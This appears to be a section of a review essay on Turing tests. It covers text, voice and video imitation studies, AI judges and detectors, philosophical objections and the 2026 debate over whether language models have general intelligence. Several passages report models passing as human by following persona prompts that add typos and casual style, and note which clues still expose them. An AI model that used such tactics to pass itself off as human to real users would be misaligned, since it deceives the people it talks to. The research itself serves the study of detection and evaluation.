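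People who read a discussion without taking part don't always judge it better when it is longer. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), 251 participants compared real online discussions with ones simulated by GPT-4o or Llama 3 and tried to pick out the real ones. Longer discussions were no easier to judge overall. At the longest length, 16 posts, participants did little better than guessing, perhaps because they lost concentration.

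Small models still fail in live group conversations. Di Maio and colleagues put people and machines in four-member chat rooms for three minutes, then asked each participant who the humans were. An answer was correct only if it named every human and nobody else, so a random guess would be right one time in eight. The 17 people were right 72% of the time. Most of them had a background in computing, which makes this the closest thing to a test with expert judges. However, they faced only open models of no more than about 20 billion parameters. These models sent about 3.5 times as many messages as people did, wrote messages more than three times as long, and made about half as many spelling mistakes.

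Wellyanto and colleagues tested a system on another kind of expert, people who knew the person it imitated. They built it to imitate one of their team, using ten years of that person's messages, and had 20 friends and colleagues chat with both for up to ten minutes. The judges picked the real person in 13 rounds. In ten other rounds, the system competed with a friend who was imitating the same person, and it won seven. Neither result differs significantly from chance. The rules also made the test easier for the system, because they set a topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and banned questions like what someone had given the person for a birthday.

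### Speech, video and pictures

No voice system passed in Li's test, which ended in September 2025. Nearly 400 people listened to recorded conversations and said whether one of the speakers was human. They judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, but the nine systems only 7% to 31% of the time. Li had even made the test considerably easier for the systems by removing every recording in which one revealed that it was a machine, evening out the pauses and leaving out many human conversations with interruptions, which the systems couldn't imitate.

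Listeners recognised the machines mainly by their mechanically regular rhythm, misplaced stress and lack of "um"s, hedges and audible breaths. The machines' answers were nearly as coherent as people's, and they remembered what had been said. Listeners who knew AI well were right 79% of the time, while those who knew it least were right 64% of the time. Experience helped much more clearly here than it did in Jones and Bergen's text tests. The full-duplex systems of late 2026 may do better, since they can interrupt and be interrupted.

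A year later, the American company Tavus claimed the first pass over live video. Tavus' *Griffin* reports that 48% of people who spoke to its animated avatar for one minute took it for a real person, while no earlier system had exceeded 2%. According to Mediasat's *Tavus says its Griffin AI passed a Turing test over video* (2026), this was 26 of 54 participants, and the company had told them all beforehand that they would meet a human. The improvement is very large, but the participants weren't interrogators, and about half of them still decided that they hadn't met a human.

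Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues extended their earlier research to 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026). The machines wrote captions, gave word associations, held conversations, named the objects and colours in pictures, and predicted where people would look.

In the earlier version, judges were right about 57% of captions, 53% of word associations and 57% of conversations, where guessing would give 50%. Those results are close to a pass, but in most cases the judge saw a single answer and couldn't ask a follow-up question. In the same researchers' live game, nobody mistook GPT-3.5 for a person, which is a reason not to treat the two kinds of test as equivalent.

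### Who was first?

The answer changes with the meaning of "pass", and language models are not first under all of them.

| What counts as a pass | First system | Year | Language-model-based? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors reading transcripts struggle to tell it from a patient | PARRY | 1972 | No |
| It fools 30% of judges in a five-minute contest with no set topic | Eugene Goostman | 2014 | No |
| As the only witness, it convinces at least half of its interrogators | GPT-4 | 2024 | Yes |
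| Interrogators can't tell it from a human rival in five minutes | GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 | 2025 | Yes |
| They can't do so in 15 minutes | GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 | 2026 | Yes |
| Expert judges can't do so in two hours | None so far | – | – |

If spectators' votes counted, Cleverbot would come before Eugene Goostman, so the early rows depend heavily on who was judging. From the fourth row on, every system is a language model with post-training and a prompt. None of them counts as a language model under the narrow definition, since nobody has reported a pass by a base model on its own.

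Turing's own criterion is harder to apply, because Jones and Bergen didn't run the game in which a man poses as a woman. If men generally fool the interrogator 57% of the time, as they did in New Zealand, GPT-4.5 comfortably exceeded the standard and Llama 3.1 roughly matched it. This comparison mixes two groups of people and rests on only 37 games. But Temtsin and colleagues found no significant difference between the men's success rate and 50%, and concluded that researchers could use 50% as the standard. For tests scored this way, they recommend a limit of 14 to 23 minutes. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games fall within that range, so GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 passed under conditions close to what some of the strictest critics of earlier claims had proposed.

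GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 share the five-minute record because Jones and Bergen tested them in the same experiment, but only GPT-4.5 beat the human witnesses in both groups. Meta had released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, seven months before GPT-4.5 came out, so a model that could pass was available for months before anyone found out. GPT-4o is older still, but Jones and Bergen gave it only the basic prompt, so nobody knows how it would have done in these games with a persona.

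## What a pass shows about intelligence

Turing's 1950 paper is about whether machines can think. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out that the word "intelligence" occurs only once in the paper after the title. Drawing a conclusion about intelligence from a pass requires a further argument, and Turing supplied only part of one.

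### From good answers to thinking

Jefferson had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that other people think, because you would have to be the other person to find out. In practice we judge by how people talk. He imagined an examiner asking a machine why its poem mentions a summer's day, and whether a spring day or a winter's day would have done as well. If the machine kept giving sensible answers, he thought, few people would dismiss it as a trick. Jones and Bergen sum up the argument by saying that if people can't tell the two witnesses apart, they have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent.

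Dennett defended the test in 1985 as a quick probe, a small sample of conversation from which one can infer a great deal. One of his examples was the sentence "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader needs to know something about committees, protests and politics. Nobody could prepare a machine for every question of this kind, so Dennett concluded that a machine that could pass an unrestricted test could also do indefinitely many other intelligent things.

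Language models now interpret such sentences routinely, so a judge no longer learns much by asking about them. But Dennett's argument depends on the judge being free to ask about anything and using that freedom. Few interrogators in Jones and Bergen's games used it to test knowledge or reasoning, so those passes are weak evidence for Dennett's conclusion.

### A table of every conversation

The philosopher Ned Block objected in 1981 that a machine could give all the right answers and be no more intelligent than a toaster. He imagined programmers writing down a sensible reply to everything a judge could type at any point in a conversation, up to a certain length. The machine would only have to look up the conversation so far and print the reply stored with it.

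The table would be enormous. A typical five-minute game has eight messages, four of them from the judge. Suppose each of those four has 100 characters. At 1 bit per character, which is within Shannon's range for English, there are about 2¹⁰⁰ likely versions of each message. The machine's own replies are fixed, so it needs an entry for every series of messages from the judge:

2¹⁰⁰ × 2¹⁰⁰ × 2¹⁰⁰ × 2¹⁰⁰ = 2⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 2.6 × 10¹²⁰

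The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The table would outgrow that number before the judge had typed 270 characters.

In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin considers the size of the system in Block's example irrelevant. He argues that the example shows correct behaviour doesn't logically require intelligence, but leaves open how small an unintelligent system that behaves correctly could be. He thinks language models have answered that question, since they give mostly good replies and fit on ordinary computers.

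Unlike Block's table, a language model cannot store a reply to every conversation. Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is nowhere near enough. The model has to work out its replies by methods that apply to many conversations. Maudlin could accept this and still deny that the methods amount to intelligence, but he can no longer use Block's table as support, because it clearly shows a lack of intelligence only in a machine that works nothing out.

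Maudlin has a better argument about evidence. You can usually tell at a glance whether the fruit in a grocery store is real. But a glance would no longer be enough if you learned that a large team had spent years making convincing artificial fruit and that the store might stock it. Similarly, he argues, we can infer intelligence from a person's conversation because we know the person has a human brain, but we can't do so for a machine built to produce humanlike text. This is a good reason to ask more of machines than a short chat, but a weaker reason to ignore success at work that people can't fake, such as producing a new proof that a computer has checked.

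### Questions that need a human life

The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that the Turing test was too hard, because only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass. In one of his examples, the judge asks the witness to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal. English speakers tend to dislike the name for similar reasons, though they would struggle to explain them. Those reasons depend on associations built up over years of hearing words and eating breakfast. A judge who had already asked a group of people many such questions could compare the witness's ratings with theirs.

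French concluded that the Turing test detects human intelligence rather than intelligence in general. He imagined an island where the only flying creatures are seagulls, and where philosophers decide that something can fly if nobody can distinguish it from a seagull on radar. Helicopters and bats would fail this test even though they can fly.

French underestimated how many of these associations people leave in their writing. Llama 3.1 has passed short tests even though it has never had human experiences such as eating breakfast. However, the interrogators in those tests didn't use ratings collected in advance, as French's judge would, and that judge would be harder to fool. The rock climbers who noticed something wrong with a language model's account of fear also lend him some support. His comparison with seagulls has held up better than his prediction, since a machine can fail the test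 for reasons unrelated to ability.

### Are the texts alike, or do people miss the difference?

Other critics say the test is too easy because people are easily fooled. A judge may fail to identify a machine because its answers are like a person's, or because the judge overlooks the differences. An ordinary Turing test can't distinguish these cases. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate them by measuring the differences in the text directly and seeing how well various judges used them.

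The study used answers to questions about eight short stories involving deception, irony and misunderstanding. Each question asked what a character meant or thought. The study included only correct answers, so that a judge couldn't identify the machine by its mistakes, and paired each answer from a model with one from a person. There were 119 pairs for GPT-4 and 120 for GPT-5. Each of 3,824 people saw a single pair. Half had to pick the AI's answer and half the person's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 then each judged the pairs containing its own answers.

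To measure the differences, the researchers trained a simple classifier on 12 features of the text, such as length, punctuation and typing errors. It separated GPT-4's answers from people's with 98.3% accuracy and GPT-5's with 92.5%, so GPT-5's answers were closer to human ones but still easy to recognise with the right features.

Zhao and colleagues scored the judges by d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well a judge can tell two things apart regardless of any habit of favouring one response. Suppose the judge has to say whether the AI's answer came first or second. The hit rate H is how often the judge says "first" when it did come first, and the false-alarm rate F is how often the judge says "first" when it came second. Then

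d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A judge with H = 84% and F = 16% has z-values of +1 and −1, so d′ is 2. Another judge might say "first" too readily and have H = 95% and F = 36%. This judge is right only about 80% of the time, but d′ is still 2. A judge who guesses scores 0, and one who consistently confuses people with machines scores below 0.

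Each pair received only four verdicts in each order, and z is infinite at 0% and 100%. A standard correction therefore treats four out of four as 90%, which limits d′ to about 2.56. The approximate accuracies below allow for this.

| Answers from | Judge | d′ when picking the AI | d′ when picking the person | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and people | People | 1.36 | 1.10 | 78% and 73% |
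| GPT-4 and people | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 | 65% and 27% |
| GPT-5 and people | People | 0.77 | 0.27 | 66% and 56% |
| GPT-5 and people | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 | 91% and 90% |

When people tried to pick the human answer over GPT-5's, they did little better than guessing. GPT-5 did about as well as the classifier when it was the judge, so the answers did differ in ways that people missed. Many people still treated a long answer as a sign of AI, which had worked for GPT-4 but didn't for GPT-5. The useful clues were GPT-5's denser punctuation and lack of typing errors. People who often used chatbots were better at noticing these clues when asked to pick the AI's answer.

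GPT-5 was less good at explaining its verdicts. It usually named features that affected its choices, but was sometimes wrong about which way they swayed it. For example, it described detail as a sign of AI, although detail made it more likely to choose "human".

The experiment was not a Turing test, because nobody asked GPT-5 to pose as human and the judges couldn't ask questions. A persona prompt that called for typing errors would remove one of the best clues to which answers were GPT-5's. Every answer in the experiment was correct, so GPT-5's differed from people's only in style. If a machine passes because people overlook such differences, the pass doesn't show that it writes as people do, but the differences are hardly evidence that it understands less.

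### Machines as interrogators

In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on machines that were trying to pass. They had various programs pick the person in each of 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The original interrogators had been right in 54.6% of these games.

The best judge was GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical traces of language models. It was right 89.4% of the time when it saw only the witnesses' messages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, but a persona affected their judgments much as it affected people's.

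| Judge | Machine without a persona | Machine with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| People | 68.5% | 39.9% |

GPTZero did about equally well with and without personas, so even the machines that beat human witnesses left plenty of evidence in their messages that they were machines. This fits the calculations about prediction error for an ideal judge. GPTZero identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, because ELIZA doesn't write like a language model. Claude and GPT-5.5 identified it every time.

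The language models that judged the Paris experiment mistook nearly every hidden machine for a human. They were older models, and they saw one witness at a time instead of comparing two. The newer judges may also have had an unfair advantage, because they were released after the witness models and may have seen the witnesses' writing in training.

In 1996 Stuart Watt proposed an inverse Turing test, which a machine passes if it can tell people from machines as well as human judges do. He thought the test would show whether the machine attributes minds to others as people do. GPTZero's success is a problem for that idea, because it far outperforms people at the task by examining word statistics, and nobody supposes that it attributes minds to anyone.

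### Humanlike or intelligent?

Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. More exactly, it measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person, or how badly it fits the interrogator's idea of an AI. This explains how a machine can beat real people, who may not behave as strangers expect. It also means the same machine could pass one year and fail the next, as interrogators learn what to expect.

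In 1950 the two qualities were harder to separate. No machine could discuss a sonnet or play decent chess, so its lack of ability would have given it away first. Computers have since become so good at arithmetic and recalling facts that an interrogator may take ignorance as a sign that the respondent is human.

The persona results show most clearly that success in the test is separate from intelligence. GPT-4.5 won about twice as many games with a persona as without one, although its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, which could not have answered simple exam questions.

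But passing takes more than style. GPT-4.5 had to follow its instructions through unscripted conversations and be chosen as the human over a real person in most of them. ELIZA's simple tricks won some games, but far too few to pass. A pass against a human rival is therefore evidence of considerable skill with language and social situations. A failure is much less informative, because it may result from honesty, tidy punctuation or knowing too much.

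### Has general intelligence already arrived?

In February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence at human level. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from the informal definition of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They treat the Turing test as one piece of evidence among many. According to Erika Johnson, who described the argument for their university, they sort the evidence into three levels:

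- The Turing-test level covers basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert level includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
- The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make.

They judged that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that this was enough evidence of general intelligence, since we call individual people intelligent on weaker evidence. On their view, general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike way of thinking. It also doesn't require a body, since people would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only through radio messages, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. They say independence isn't required either, and compare a model with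 the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when somebody asked.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Chen and colleagues have lowered the standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI). They say that AGI originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, whereas developers can train a model to do well on known benchmarks. They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs of people, including ones they have never seen, but nobody concludes that they reason as we do. In one experiment, models and people rated the reliability of news sources similarly. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, however, people often withheld judgement while the models remained confident.

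The point about unfamiliar situations is fair, and models' trouble with newly invented rules supports it. Other parts of the reply are out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models struggle with long tasks and that their proofs of open problems mainly recombined existing techniques, some on problems that were obscure rather than deep. By November 2026, public models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the proof found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a well-known and deep problem. The reply also cites an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but that figure depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI as well as on what it can do.

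Vannacci (2026) raises a different objection in *AI and the human mind*. He argues that intelligence is the only explanation we have when a person behaves intelligently, but that we have another explanation for a language model, because we know it works by statistical prediction of tokens. To establish general intelligence, we would need behaviour that this mechanism can't fully account for.

But no behaviour could meet that condition, since whatever a computer does follows from its mechanism. By the same reasoning, a complete account of how neurons work would show that people aren't intelligent. "It predicts tokens" also describes only how the network learned and what it outputs, not how it arrives at a particular answer. Researchers had to look inside the Othello network to discover that it was keeping track of the board. One of the four academics, Leon Bergen, says of language models that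 "we do not understand why we were successful".

Daniel Story points out in Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then accuse critics of human-centred bias for mentioning bodies, even though controlling a body is among the things human minds do. Their case is strong if physical skill doesn't count, but if it does, the models that couldn't load a dishwasher are far from human level. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises the question itself and notes that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though these were the same.

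Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, describe such systems without placing them on a single scale. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others, in patterns unlike those we know from people. A person who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly fold laundry. A machine's success at one task is a much less reliable guide to how it will do at another, so a good conversation is weaker evidence of its other abilities than it would be for a person.

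### What AI researchers expected

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* covers a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics, for a panel of the research association AAAI. Of those asked, 76% said that scaling up the AI approaches of the time was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The figure is less decisive than it looks, partly because the question covered all current approaches, not just language models. According to AAAI (2025), respondents also chose which themes to answer questions on, and only 31%, for example, answered those on robots and other embodied AI. The 76% may therefore describe only some of the 475 respondents. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, before most of the progress from reinforcement learning. Developers have done more than scale up the methods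 of 2024, so the doubters could be right about scaling but wrong about what systems built on language models will achieve.

### Tests proposed instead

The definition of AGI now has commercial consequences. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend partly on whether OpenAI has reached AGI, and under an October 2025 agreement, an expert panel must verify any claim that it has. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asks how the panel would decide.

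The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and testing whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. An opinion article, *The Einstein Test*, sets out a more general procedure. Developers submit their system's design and training method. A committee then chooses a past breakthrough, without telling them which, and supplies a dataset of everything known before it. Keeping later knowledge out of the dataset would be difficult, since even one modern footnote could reveal the answer.

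Zahavy argues in *LLMs can’t jump* (2026) that language models would fail. He thinks they have learned to find patterns and are rapidly mastering formal proof, but can't yet invent new explanations, which he calls abduction. He criticises the idea that creativity is a kind of data compression by pointing out that Einstein had very few observations to compress when he developed general relativity. The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle whether models can invent explanations, because proving a stated conjecture is different from thinking of a new theory.

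A machine that passed would have done something astonishing. But nearly every human would fail, so we couldn't tell from a machine's failure whether it had ordinary human intelligence. A language model could also fail for lack of data, because far less text survives from before 1911 than language models now learn from.

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, keep Turing's game but drop the requirement to imitate a human. Suppose A and B are two AI models. One copy of B acts as the judge and talks to a hidden partner, which is equally likely to be another copy of B or A pretending to be B. A passes if

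P(the judge is right) ≤ ½ + ε

where ε is a small allowance. They ran this with nine language models and ranked them by their results. The ranking broadly matched the models' standing on ordinary benchmarks, although no one had written any questions. The judges also asked about science and logic more often than human interrogators do.

This version makes French's objection precise. Suppose every copy of B knows a password. B can then expose any imitator, however intelligent, by asking for it. When the target is a human, what people learn from having a childhood and a body could serve as the password. Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore let A question a copy of B before the test begins. A language model gets something similar by training on what people have written, but it can't choose the questions.
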